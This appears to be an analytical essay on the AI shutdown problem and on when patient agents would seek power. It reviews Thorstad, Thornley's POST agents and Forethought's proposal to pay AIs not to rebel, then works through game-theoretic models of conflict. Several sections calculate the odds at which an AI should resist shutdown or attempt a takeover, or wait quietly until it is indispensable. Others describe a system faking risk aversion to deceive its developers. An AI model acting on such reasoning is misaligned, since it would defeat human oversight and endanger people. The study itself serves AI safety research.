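Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes the use of the proofs as evidence that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, but not the proofs themselves. He argues that the relevant case for that claim is one in which an agent's actions would lead to catastrophe and humans have asked it to stop. An agent may generally prefer to continue but still prefer to stop when asked. For example, Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it has picked up on a walk than not, but it drops it when he tells it to.

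Thorstad gives two reasons why a shutdown request could change an agent's choice. The request is evidence that continuing might have terrible results, and an agent that cares about human preferences may want to honour the request for its own sake. The first reason can be very strong. Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward per step, and the request leads it to believe there is a 2 per cent chance that it will lose 100 units per step if it continues. Its expected reward per step for continuing falls from 1 to about −1. It would now give up some reward to be shut down, and a more patient agent would give up more.

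This works only if the agent counts harm to humans as a loss. An agent that cares only about paperclips would learn from the request only that someone is about to press the shutdown button. Thorstad replies that anyone who predicts catastrophe has to argue that agents will be this indifferent. Thornley argues for the much weaker claim that it is hard to create agents that always do what humans want. Thorstad illustrates the difference with his dog, which sometimes disobeys him but will not eat him.

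This is a good objection to inferring catastrophe from the theorems, but it weakens the claim about patience less. The agent's concern for human wishes affects whether it wants to continue and how much it dislikes tampering. If it still wants to continue, greater patience increases how much it would give up to do so.

Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) that applies only to sufficiently patient agents. In their model, a trained agent enters a situation it never met in training, where it can shut itself down or go on to other states. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to makes shutdown no longer optimal, provided γ is close enough to 1. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training,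 so the more states it can keep returning to, the less likely it is to accept shutdown.

Thorstad rejects that assumption because AI systems apply what they learn to new cases. A system that would not steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if its training included no albino snakes. If he is right, what an agent has learned about shutdown requests predicts its response to a new one better than a count of possible reward functions does.

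### Agents with no preference about how long they last

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a remedy that drops the assumption of complete preferences. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is a whole course of events and its length is the time until shutdown. A POST agent prefers five facts to four if both lives are equally long. It has no preference between a short life and a long one, and picks at random if it has to choose. Adding a fact to either life would not make the agent prefer it, so the agent does not consider the two exactly equal either. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, and the second theorem does not apply to it.

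Real agents can rarely choose how long they will last, but they can make a longer life more likely. Thornley argues that a competent agent with no preference about how long it lasts will be neutral, meaning that it never gives anything up to shift probability between lives of different lengths. He compares the agent to a customer who gets a free ice cream in a flavour chosen by spinning a wheel. If the customer has no preference among the flavours, they would not bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

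In his example, an agent that wants only paperclips can allow or resist shutdown. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip at the first step and has a 10 per cent chance of surviving to make two more. If it resists, it makes none at first but has a 90 per cent chance of surviving to make two. Resisting gives an average of 1.8 paperclips and allowing gives 1.2, so an agent that maximises its average output resists. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of life. It allows shutdown because doing so gives more paperclips in both cases: one rather than none in the short life, and three rather than two in the long life. In the earlier illustration, a neutral agent would give up nothing to reduce the threat, whatever its γ.

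Such an agent can still be patient within its lifetime. Thornley describes a choice between earning $1 for a user now and earning $3 at the next step, with a 1 per cent chance of shutdown in between. Neutrality alone does not determine the choice, because taking the $1 is better in a short life and waiting is better in a long one. With some further conditions, Thornley derives a stronger rule, under which the agent scores each option by a weighted sum of its results across the possible lengths of life. The weights are fixed in training and do not depend on how likely each length is. With equal weights, taking the $1 scores 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits.

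Under the rule, a higher risk of shutdown also doesn't make the agent less patient. If shutdown before the second step were 99 per cent likely, an ordinary agent would take the $1, because waiting would earn only 3 cents on average. The neutral agent with equal weights would still wait. Designers can give short lives more weight in training, but the agent will not adjust those weights itself when its chance of being shut down changes.

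Neutrality removes a reason to be cautious as well as a reason to resist shutdown. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and it will earn another $100 if it survives to the next step. Its chance of surviving is 99 per cent if it works and 1 per cent if it steals. Working therefore earns about $100 on average and stealing about $3, but a neutral agent steals, because stealing earns $1 more whether or not it survives. An ordinary patient agent would work, because stealing would probably lose it the later $100.

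Thornley accepts that this recklessness is a drawback. He replies that humans can shut the agent down, since it will not resist, and retrain it to count stealing as bad. That is reasonable for small thefts, but it does not help if the first reckless act causes permanent damage. The agent is still careful about other dangers, because the length of its life depends only on when it receives the shutdown signal. Thornley's rubbish-collecting robot, for example, waits for a gap in the traffic because a collision would leave it useless for the rest of the same lifetime.

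There are also cases in which a neutral agent might resist. If it resists and survives, it may take this as evidence that it is powerful and can expect to make ten paperclips at the next step instead of two. Resisting then leads to a better outcome in the long life and a worse one in the short life, so neutrality no longer rules it out. Thornley expects an agent in this position to resist openly and use few resources, because it has no reason to use more on a method that is more likely to work. That seems plausible, but the agent might not resist openly if the method that uses the fewest resources is hard to notice.

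Thorstad mainly objects that the remedy makes agents perform worse. He compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off if they have not paid their taxes. That reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley answers a similar objection based on an example from the decision theorist James M. Joyce, in which a shady character asks a driver for $10 to protect a parked car. Whether or not the windscreen is smashed, the driver would rather have kept the money, but paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley points out that the driver would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than save the money and have a smashed one. A neutral agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one, so it is not making a mistake by its own preferences.

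A neutral agent's users can still lose out. Thorstad describes a small grid where an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. A neutral agent presses the button only half the time, however many coins it could collect with the extra steps. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave this way. In *Towards shutdownable agents*, they accept that the number of coins an agent can expect to collect is closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness than the measure they used. The loss arises only when the agent controls how long it runs, so users can avoid much of it by setting the run's length themselves.

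## When a bid for power could end the agent: the decision worked through

An agent that resists shutdown is trying to keep the future it already has, while one that makes a bid for power risks that future to get a better one. The case for caution starts from how much the agent would lose by failing. Nicholas Agar gives the most detailed version of this argument, which he applies to people who no longer age.

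### What people who do not age would have to lose

Agar's prediction that ageless people would skip the cinema is part of his larger claim, in *Humanity's End*, that the fear of death would dominate their lives. Bhattacharya and Simpson quote his example of snorkelling on a tropical reef, which is exciting partly because it is slightly dangerous. He thinks ageless people would find it madly reckless. Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist who campaigns for research to end ageing, has predicted that a society without ageing would ban driving.

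*Who Wants to Live Forever?* (2011), a blog post about Agar's argument, extends it to violence. Ageless people would have little interest in seeking glory in battle, so wars might become rare, although societies whose members still aged might find ageless societies easy to attack. The post also suggests that ageless people would treat gradual dangers differently from sudden ones. They could go on smoking if medicine could repair the damage, but it could not bring back someone who died in a crash. If this is right, a long future discourages sudden grabs for power much more than gradual accumulation of it.

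The blogger complains that Agar offers no calculation, but one is easy to make. Suppose a trip to the cinema carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. At γ = 0.999 per year, the eighty-year life from the earlier comparison is worth 77 good years now, and the thousand-year life is worth 632. Someone with eighty years left therefore loses about 40 minutes on average by taking the risk. For someone with a thousand years left, the average loss is about five and a half hours, which is more than most films are worth. At γ = 0.9, the average loss is about five minutes for both people.

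Agar's conclusion therefore holds for patient people if the risk is that high. If it is one in ten million, the ageless person's expected loss from the trip is only 33 minutes, and many would go. People can also reduce the risk. De Grey later suggested that they would build better-protected cars instead of giving up driving. Bhattacharya and Simpson note that the American death rate per mile driven has already fallen to a fifth of its 1950 level.

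Bhattacharya and Simpson also cite evidence that most drivers believe they are safer and more skilful than average, and that people are especially optimistic when they feel in control. Someone this optimistic might well overestimate the odds that a bid for power would succeed, and having a long future to lose would not correct the mistake.

Nobody seems to have made the full argument that an AI with a long future would turn down a chance to grab power because it had too much to lose. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, comes close. He argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have no natural lifespan because backups could preserve it, and would therefore give the future much more weight than a human does. In his model, such a system wants zinc that humans produce. It can seize all the zinc, after which humans produce much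 less, or take a share at every step, like a tax.

Suppose that seizing everything brings the system 10 units now and 1 unit at each later step, while taxing brings 4 units at every step. Taxing is better if γ is above two thirds. But Thompson's system already has power over humans and cannot fail. His model shows why a patient ruler might be moderate, as long as its subjects produce something it wants, but it doesn't show whether a patient agent would risk its existence to become a ruler.

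### The odds an agent needs

A simple model can test the argument for caution. Suppose that under the status quo the agent receives u units of reward per step and faces a hazard of h. A bid for power succeeds with probability p, and the agent then receives U units per step and faces a hazard of h′. If the bid fails, the agent receives nothing from then on.

The status quo is worth u/[1−γ(1−h)], because γ(1−h) is the agent's combined discount factor. The grab is worth p × U/[1−γ(1−h′)]. The agent should therefore attempt it if

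p > (u/U) × [1−γ(1−h′)] / [1−γ(1−h)]

Suppose success would double the agent's reward, so u/U = 0.5. If the hazard is the same before and after the grab, the two expressions in square brackets cancel. The agent then needs a probability of success above 0.5, however patient it is, because a longer future again multiplies the value of trying and the value of not trying by the same factor.

Patience matters in Agar's example because a film gives one evening's pleasure however long the viewer lives, whereas power can bring rewards at every step. Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward per step and faces no other danger. A 1 per cent risk of immediate death lowers its expected discounted reward by 0.1 units at γ = 0.9, 1 unit at γ = 0.99 and 10 units at γ = 0.999. For a single bonus of half a unit, only the agent with γ = 0.9 should take the risk. But all three should take it for a permanent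 rise of more than about 1 per cent in reward per step.

So a long future discourages risks taken for brief gains, but does not by itself discourage risks taken for lasting power. Patience changes the odds of success an agent needs to justify a bid for power if success would also change the hazard the agent faces. The table gives the lowest odds that justify a bid when success doubles the reward.

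| Hazard per step | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% before and after | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5% before, 0.5% after (power brings safety) | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0.5% before, 5% after (power brings danger) | 0.52 | 0.69 | never | never |

If power brings safety, patience makes the agent much more willing to risk a bid for it. At γ = 0.99, a 5 per cent hazard limits the agent's effective horizon to about 17 steps, and winning would extend it to 67. The agent would get twice the reward per step for about four times as long, so it should accept a bid that fails six times in seven. An agent with γ = 0.5 hardly looks beyond the next two steps, so the extra safety is worth little to it.

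If holding power is dangerous, patience makes the agent more cautious. At γ = 0.99, success would cut its horizon from 67 steps to 17, and doubling its reward would not make up for this. For any γ above about 0.96, the agent should refuse power even if it is certain to get it. The argument for caution works here because of the danger of holding power, since the danger of the attempt itself has the same effect at every γ.

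The agent's circumstances determine which case applies. An AI system that humans may switch off would remove a major threat to itself by taking control, unless rivals responded by attacking it. Someone with a quiet post in a stable country might give up safety by seizing the presidency.

Saklakov's model is an extreme version of the case in which power brings safety. A takeover cannot fail and completely removes the hazard of shutdown, so the AI system only has to weigh that benefit against the reward it would give up by taking over. With γ = 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step, it should take over if it would give up less than 48.75 steps' worth of reward. With γ = 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance, the limit is about 3.7 steps' worth. With γ = 0.999 and a 1 per cent chance, his formula gives a limit of about 908 steps' worth.

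These limits would be much lower if the takeover could fail. Suppose that the system loses only one step of reward by making the attempt, but gets nothing more if it fails. At a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step, the takeover is then worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 51 per cent at γ = 0.99, or above 9 per cent at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.9, it isn't worth attempting even if success is certain. Greater patience still favours the takeover, but at γ = 0.99 the system would turn down an attempt with a 40 per cent chance of success.

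The better an agent's status quo, the higher the chance of success it needs to justify a bid for power. If the hazard is the same with or without power, an agent that already has 80 per cent of what it could win needs a chance above 0.8, while one that has 1 per cent needs a chance above 0.01. But a patient agent with a comfortable status quo needs a much lower chance if that status quo is also dangerous. If power would cut the hazard from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, an agent with γ = 0.99 and 80 per cent of what it could win should make the bid when its chance of success is above about 0.2. If the hazard of its status quo were also 0.5 per cent, this threshold would rise to 0.8.

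All of this assumes that a failed bid ends the agent. The backups that give Thompson's system a long life might also let it survive a failed bid. If the hazards are equal, success doubles the reward, and failure halves it, the agent needs a chance of success above one third, instead of the one half it needs when failure ends it. This threshold doesn't depend on γ either. Agar's ageless people have no backups, so his argument may not apply to an AI system that lives long because it has copies.

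### How far ahead the agent has to look

In the model, a successful bid for power benefits the agent immediately. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI system has a motive to take over the world only if its temporal horizon is long enough, meaning that it cares about a period in which the takeover could succeed and it could then use its power. If it only has to fetch coffee within five minutes, and a takeover would take longer, taking over would not help.

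Adding a delay shows how this condition works. Suppose there are no hazards and success doubles the agent's reward, but the agent earns nothing for the first 10 steps after it acts. The chance of success it needs is then 0.5/γ¹⁰. At γ = 0.9 this is above 1, so no grab is worth attempting. At γ = 0.99 it is 0.55, and at γ = 0.999 it is 0.505. If the delay is 100 steps, the agent with γ = 0.99 should also refuse every grab, while the one with γ = 0.999 needs a 0.55 chance of success.

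An agent therefore needs some patience before a slow grab for power makes sense. Once its effective horizon is much longer than the delay, more patience makes little difference, because the threshold falls toward 0.5 but never below it. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 could turn a harmless agent into a dangerous one, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 might have almost no effect.

Carlsmith thinks that people will build AI systems with fairly long horizons because they will want them to do things such as run a company or make money over a year. The usual arguments about AI takeover often go further and assume that these systems will care about the entire future, which he considers a weak point. The delay calculation suggests that the systems need not care about a future that distant. A system already meets the condition if its horizon is several times as long as a takeover would take.

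### Waiting for better odds

So far the agent has had to choose between acting now and never acting. Often it could also wait, and its odds might improve as it gained resources. Suppose the status quo yields 0.2 units per step, success would yield 1, and there are no hazards. The chance of success rises steadily from 0.5 now to 0.9 in 20 steps, then stays there.

| Plan | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 |
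|---|---|---|
| Never grab | 2.0 | 20 |
| Grab now | 5.0 | 50 |
| Grab after 20 steps | 2.9 | 77 |

The agent with γ = 0.9 should grab power now, because better odds in 20 steps are not worth the delay. The agent with γ = 0.99 should wait the full 20 steps. For values of γ between about 0.94 and 0.97, the best time is somewhere in between. In this example, patience delays the grab but doesn't prevent it. Someone who watched the two agents for only 10 steps would see the impatient one attempt a grab and the patient one do nothing, and might wrongly conclude that patience makes agents peaceful.

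The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy describes such a wait in IAI's essay on patient superintelligence. He imagines an AI system that spends decades making itself indispensable to energy grids, financial systems and supply chains. It would arouse little suspicion and run little risk, and by the time it acted openly, people could no longer resist effectively.

Waiting is less attractive if the agent might be shut down in the meantime. Suppose the patient agent (γ = 0.99) has a 1 per cent chance of being shut down at each step until it tries to seize power, and no chance after it succeeds. Waiting 20 steps is then worth about 64 units, still more than the 50 it gets by acting now. If the chance is 5 per cent, waiting is worth only 29 units, and the agent should act at once. Saklakov notes that his now-or-never analysis would be more complex if waiting improved the odds.

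Waiting may also remove an agent's reason to grab power. Suppose its reward from the status quo rises from 0.2 to 0.95 per step over the same 20 steps as it gains influence peacefully. After that, a grab would risk 0.95 units per step for a 0.9 chance of 1 unit per step, which is a bad bet. At γ = 0.99, the agent should never attempt the grab. An AI system that had made itself indispensable might be in this position if people let it use its influence for its own goals and it didn't expect them to take that influence away.

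### Small risks that add up

Even when an agent accumulates power gradually, few steps are completely safe in practice. If it takes 100 steps that each carry a 1 per cent risk of ending it, its chance of surviving them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A long series of small risks can therefore be as dangerous as a single grab for power.

A patient agent might still take these steps. Suppose that each one permanently raises its income by 2 per cent, and that it takes all 100 in quick succession. Each step is worth taking, because the 0.99 chance of survival multiplied by 1.02 is slightly more than 1. After all 100, the agent will have about 7.2 times its original income if it survives and nothing if it doesn't. Its expected income is about 2.7 times the original, even though it probably won't survive. Because the gains last as long as the agent does, this calculation is the same for every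 γ.

Patience matters again if the risks never stop. An agent that takes a 1 per cent risk at every step can't have an effective horizon longer than 100 steps, so it loses much of its reason to invest for the far future. If it plans to make long-term investments later, it should stop taking such risks once they no longer bring large gains.

These calculations assume that the agent is risk-neutral. Even mild risk aversion can change the decision. Suppose the agent values income by its square root, so that four times the income is only twice as good. Each of the 100 steps then multiplies the value of its future by 0.99 × √1.02, which is slightly less than 1, so the agent should refuse them all.

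### Paying an agent not to rebel

Forethought's proposal relies on risk aversion so that a small offer would be enough to keep an AI system peaceful. It starts with a system that wants only paperclips and believes that a rebellion has an even chance of giving it control of the universe. If the system is neutral towards risk, people would have to offer it more than half of the universe's resources to keep it peaceful. With that much, it might soon be able to seize the rest. It might also not believe the offer. Making the system more patient would not reduce the offer needed if the offered resources and the gains from rebellion arrived at the same times.

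Forethought therefore suggests training AI systems to value wealth roughly as 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the system's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments, and α sets how risk-averse it is. In Forethought's main example, α = 0.01, so the system values $100 at 0.63, $394 at 0.98, and no amount at more than 1.

Suppose this system thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success, and that there is a 51 per cent chance people will pay what they promise. Rebelling is worth at most 0.5 to it. A promise of about $394 is worth slightly more, so the system cooperates. If it were certain that people would pay, a promise of about $70 would be enough.

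The $394 is a present value, which people could pay as a steady wage. Forethought calculates that about 10 cents a day would be enough if the system discounts future payments by 10 per cent a year. At 1 per cent a year, about 1 cent a day has the same present value. A patient system is therefore cheaper to keep peaceful, because it gives much more weight to payments in later decades.

One can also fix the wage and calculate how likely a rebellion must be to succeed before the system would prefer it. The table gives this probability for a guaranteed wage of 10 cents a day.

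| Yearly discounting | Present value of the wage | Odds needed for rebellion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $73 | 52% |
| 10% | $365 | 97% |
| 1% | $3,650 | almost 100% |

Here patience makes an agent more cautious about trying to seize power, even though success would bring lasting power. In the earlier model, a longer future increased the value of the status quo and the value of success in the same proportion. In this one, success already has nearly the highest value possible, so a longer future increases only the value of the wage. This result depends on a limit to how much the system values wealth. Without one, a patient system could still rebel for a large enough prize.

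Patience also makes it cheaper to delay payment, which people may want to do with safety research until they can judge its quality. In Forethought's example, a system that discounts by 10 per cent a year needs about $633 if it has to wait five years. At 1 per cent, it would need about $414.

Under Forethought's formula, an agent accepts and refuses the same gambles whatever its wealth, whereas many people become more willing to gamble as they get richer. A patient AI system with these preferences would therefore not become more inclined to rebel as it saved its wages.

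Forethought acknowledges that the payment works only if the system thinks it is more likely to be paid than to succeed in a rebellion. A very powerful system might be almost certain of success, and then no wage would be enough. However patient it is, a system that puts its chance of being paid at 51 per cent will prefer a rebellion with better odds. Forethought hopes to make deals with earlier, weaker systems and use their work to make later ones safe.

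Too much risk aversion would also cause trouble. A system with a much higher α would rather steal $10 with 99 per cent certainty than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394, whereas the system in the main example would cooperate. A system could be much less risk-averse than the one in the main example and still be affordable to pay. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the necessary payment would rise to $3.94 million in present value, which is about $1,000 a day at 10 per cent discounting or $108 a day at 1 per cent. Forethought thinks a very capable system's work could easily cover $1,000 a day.

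A risk-averse system might even see rebellion as the safer choice. If it cares how many paperclips exist in the distant future, controlling the world could make that number more predictable than cooperating would. Forethought argues that slightly higher pay would outweigh this motive.

Training is the most serious difficulty, because developers can offer AI systems gambles over small sums but cannot safely offer them a real chance to take over the world. Forethought suggests training systems on prizes below $1,000 and testing them on prizes up to $100,000. It reports early experiments in which language models learned risk aversion at low stakes and carried it over substantially, but imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. Those high stakes were hypothetical, so the experiments are weak evidence of what a system would do with a real opportunity to take over.

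A system might also pretend to be risk-averse. Forethought, drawing on Carlsmith's work, says that to deceive developers in this way, a system must understand that it is in training and care about the longer term. An impatient system would gain little by hiding its goals for months to rebel later, but a patient one would have a reason to do so if it had acquired ambitious goals before its training in risk aversion began. Forethought hopes that developers can teach risk aversion before a system meets both conditions.

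## Patient rivals: when a longer future brings peace and when it brings conflict

In the calculations about paying an AI system not to rebel, the chance that people would keep their promise was fixed. Real rivals choose whether to keep their promises, partly based on how much they care about the future. Economists and political scientists have studied rivals who face each other repeatedly, and have found that patience can keep the peace or lead to war.

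### How patience supports cooperation

Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), in *Why Does the Folk Theorem Do Not Seem to Work*, model two countries that dispute a resource. Suppose the resource is worth 100 units in every period. If neither country arms, each gets 50. If only one arms, it can demand the whole 100 with even a tiny force, spending almost nothing. If both arm, each spends 25 and they still split the resource evenly, so each is left with 25. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating although both would be better off if neither did.

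Countries that meet only once will arm. If they meet in every period, each can threaten to arm forever after the other cheats. A country that keeps the peace then gets 50 in each period, for a discounted total of 50/(1−γ). One that cheats gets 100 in the first period and 25 in each later period, for a total of 100 + 25γ/(1−γ). Keeping the peace is at least as good as cheating if γ is 2/3 or more. At γ = 0.5, peace is worth 100 and cheating is worth 125, but at γ = 0.9, peace is worth 500 and cheating is worth 325.

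"The shadow of the future" is economists' term for how much later rounds count in a present decision. It depends on patience and on the chance that the interaction continues. If two countries with γ = 0.9 have a 30 per cent chance in each period of never meeting again, their effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is too low to prevent cheating.

Less patient countries can still limit their arms. In this model, the lowest level of arms that keeps the peace falls from 25 units each at γ = 0 to about 10 at γ = 0.3 and 3 at γ = 0.5, and reaches zero at γ = 2/3.

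Caro-Burnett and colleagues also let the value of the resource vary. If it is worth 50 or 150 with equal probability, cheating is most tempting when it is worth 150, so complete disarmament now requires a γ of at least 0.75. When γ is between about 0.54 and 0.75, the countries can disarm when the resource is worth 50 but must build up some arms to help keep the peace when it is worth 150.

These examples illustrate the folk theorem, which is that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the others could hold them down to. Cooperation is only one such outcome, and two very patient countries will both arm for ever if each expects the other to. Threats to punish cheating may also be hard to believe. Once a country has cheated, both countries would gain if the other forgave it and they started again, and a country that expects forgiveness has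 less reason not to cheat.

### When winning means never having to arm again

Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) reach the opposite conclusion in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* In their model of conflict over time, the more rivals value the future, the more they waste on fighting over resources. They also waste more when they start with more resources, when those resources can grow faster, and when conflict is more effective. Force used today improves a side's position later, so a side that cares more about the future has more reason to arm now.

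*Conflict Without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (2000), by Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas, separates arming from war, unlike Skaperdas and Syropoulos's analysis. The rivals know each other's strength and could always avoid the destruction of war by dividing the resource peacefully. They may still fight, because both sides must keep arming after a settlement, whereas a victory can remove the rival and the need for arms.

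An example based on a model in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2005) shows how patience affects this choice. Two risk-neutral sides share 100 units per period. They cannot make a binding agreement to disarm, so in peace each spends 20 on arms and keeps 30. If they go to war, each still spends 20 on arms, and the fighting destroys 40 of that period's 100 units. Each side has an even chance of winning. The winner takes the remaining 60 and then all 100 in every later period, without needing arms, while the loser gets nothing.

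Peace is worth 30/(1−γ) to each side. War is worth 10 + 50γ/(1−γ), which is half of (60 + 100γ/(1−γ)) minus the 20 spent on arms.

| γ | Value of peace to each side | Value of war to each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 43 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 460 |
| 0.99 | 3,000 | 4,960 |

War leaves the two sides better off in total than peace only when the discount factor γ is above 0.5. Together they lose 40 units to war now and save 40 units of arms in every later period. Above γ = 0.5, the savings are worth more than the loss, so any offer large enough to keep the peace would leave the side making it worse off than if it fought.

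In the single-agent model, patience did not change the odds an agent needed when success brought lasting gains and left the hazard unchanged. Patience matters here because the destruction comes first and the gains come later. To justify fighting, a side that gets 30 units per period in peace needs a 50 per cent chance of victory at γ = 0.5, but only 33 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 30 per cent at γ = 0.99. These figures assume risk-neutral sides. At γ = 0.9, an even chance of gaining 940 or losing 20 averages 460, but a risk-averse side might prefer the certain 300 from peace.

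McBride and Skaperdas use their model to explain why civil wars are common in poor countries. If the sides had 200 units to share and war still destroyed 40 per cent, they would lose 80 units instead of 40, and peace would be better for any γ up to 2/3. McBride and Skaperdas also prove that requiring more victories to remove a rival makes peace more likely but never guarantees it. For example, suppose the first battle is even, its winner has a 75 per cent chance of winning the next, and a side must get two battles ahead to remove its rival. With 100 units to share and 40 destroyed in each battle, the sides should keep the peace up to a γ of about 0.75.

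The example keeps arms spending fixed, which makes war look better than it would be if the sides could choose how much to spend. In McBride and Skaperdas's model, a side preparing for a decisive war spends as much as the discounted total of its arms spending in an endless peace. At γ = 0.9, that is ten times its spending in one period of peace.

Suppose each side in the example can choose how much to spend on arms before a war, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. At γ = 0.9 the winner gets 960, and each side spends 240. Each side's expected net payoff is then 240, which is less than the 300 it would get from peace. But if one side spent only 20, the other could spend about 119, win with a probability of 86 per cent and expect a net payoff of about 700. The sides are again in a prisoner's dilemma, but now a side that is cheated probably won't survive to retaliate.

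### Why a stronger rival's promises may be worthless

A commitment problem arises when a peaceful deal fails because one side will later be able and willing to break it. In the arms example, neither side can trust the other to stay disarmed. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) emphasise that the problem can also arise because one side's strength may be about to change.

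Suppose the winner of a war gets 100 units per period for good. The declining side would win a war now with probability p, but from the next period on its chance will be only q. Attacking now is worth 100p/(1−γ). If the declining side waits, the most its rival can give it today is the whole 100. From the next period on, the rival will pay only enough to prevent a war at the new odds, which is worth 100q/(1−γ) at that point. The declining side should therefore attack now if

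γ > (1−p)/(1−q)

If a side's chance of winning is about to fall from 70 to 40 per cent, it should attack if its discount factor, γ, is above 0.5. If the chance is about to fall only from 55 to 50 per cent, γ must be above 0.9. These thresholds ignore the cost of war, and a single cost of 40 units to each side raises them to about 0.60 and 0.91. The closer γ is to 1, the smaller the loss of strength that justifies a preventive war, because a patient side cares about all the later periods in which it will be weaker.

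The rising side would promise to keep giving its rival as much as before, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger. Slow changes are less dangerous, because the rising side can compensate its rival at each step. If the same fall from 55 to 50 per cent takes five equal steps, the declining side should attack only if γ is above about 0.98.

In *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, Wiseman (2016) studies firms that can share a market at high prices or start a price war to bankrupt their rivals. Each firm's financial strength rises and falls at random, and a stronger firm is more likely to survive a price war.

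Suppose either of two very patient firms could earn 100 units per period as a monopoly, or the two could share the same amount by cooperating. The stronger firm has a 70 per cent chance of winning a price war, so it will not cooperate for much less than 70 per period. The weaker firm would promise that much, but their positions will eventually reverse, and then it will demand 70 too, which is more than the 100 units can cover. Wiseman proves that under conditions like these, including that no new competitors enter, sufficiently patient firms start a price war almost at once and continue until at most one is left.

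Wiseman describes a price war between steamboat companies in New York from 1824 to 1826. The Union Line, run by Cornelius Vanderbilt, at one point gave passengers both the trip and dinner for free. It could afford the losses, and its poorer competitor collapsed. Such cases show that firms sometimes fight this way, but they do not measure how patient the firms were. Wiseman also finds that moderate increases in patience can make cooperation easier or harder. A patient firm is less tempted to undercut its rival for a quick profit, but it is also more willing to bear the losses of a price war that could lead to a monopoly.

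### Whether the loser can come back

McBride and Skaperdas assume that rivals respond only to the current situation and do not punish earlier conduct. Perhaps patience leads to war in their model only because they leave out the threats that support cooperation in repeated games. Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023) include those threats in *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace*, a revision of their earlier paper, and assume that diplomacy always finds the best agreement the two countries could sustain. But in their model, the winner of a war occasionally gets the chance to eliminate the loser by paying a fixed cost.

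If elimination is permanent, the countries cannot avoid war once they are patient enough, whatever elimination costs. Suppose two disarmed countries share 100 units equally each period, and one has a chance to eliminate the other at a cost of 500 units. The attacker is sure to win because its rival is unarmed. The war destroys 40 units that period, so the attacker gets 60, pays 500 and then receives 100 in every later period. Attacking is better than sharing if γ is above about 0.91. Under the payoffs used earlier, ordinary cheating is tempting if γ is below 2/3. The countries would therefore cheat at γ = 0.5, keep the peace at γ = 0.8 and attack at the first opportunity at γ = 0.95.

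Patient countries in this model still cooperate while neither can eliminate the other, but even a long peace ends as soon as one has a chance to destroy the other for good. Both countries expect this war and arm heavily for it, because its outcome also determines what they get in every later period. As γ approaches 1, each can expect the equivalent of only 25 units per period, half of what permanent disarmed peace would give it.

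The result changes if the loser can recover. In the 2023 version of the model, Caro-Burnett and colleagues suppose that an eliminated country has a fixed chance, r, of returning in each period. They prove that disarmed peace is then possible if the countries are patient enough. A key condition in their proof is γ(1+r) > 1, so γ must be above about 0.91 if r is 10 per cent, and above about 0.99 if r is 1 per cent. This means the effective horizon must be slightly longer than the average time the loser takes to return. A country that looks this far ahead expects its monopoly to end and the returning rival to be able to punish it.

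In these models, the effect of patience depends mainly on whether the loser survives to retaliate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma it always does, so patience deters cheating by giving future punishment more weight. If victory removes the rival for good, there is no retaliation to fear, and a more patient player has more reason to fight because it places more value on the lasting gains from winning.

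Theorems about other games fit this pattern. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, extend the folk theorem to games in which the players' situation changes over time. They assume that no single player can stop the situation from changing, so the current situation need not matter much in the distant future. Bankruptcy breaks this condition in Wiseman's model, because a bankrupt firm never returns.

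The possibility of new rivals can have a similar effect to the loser's return. Wiseman finds that it can help existing firms cooperate. A newcomer might risk a price war against one firm but not against two, so a firm that bankrupted its only rival would expose itself to attack, which corresponds to a higher hazard in the single-agent model.

Real conflicts do not always fit either extreme. Caro-Burnett and colleagues mention Napoleon, who returned from exile on Elba within a year, and Iraq, which spent a decade rebuilding its forces after the Gulf War of 1991. They acknowledge that their model leaves out alliances, a serious omission because an ally of the loser could punish the winner even if the loser never recovered.

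### Trade and lasting damage

Victory is less attractive if the rival produces something the winner wants. In *International Trade and Stable Resolutions of Resource Disputes*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2022) model two countries that dispute a resource over two periods and can trade if they stay at peace. War destroys part of the resource in both periods and ends trade, but the winner no longer has to arm. As in the earlier models, peace is more likely when countries give less weight to the future. Peace is also more likely when war is very destructive, or when the countries make very different goods and so gain more from trade.

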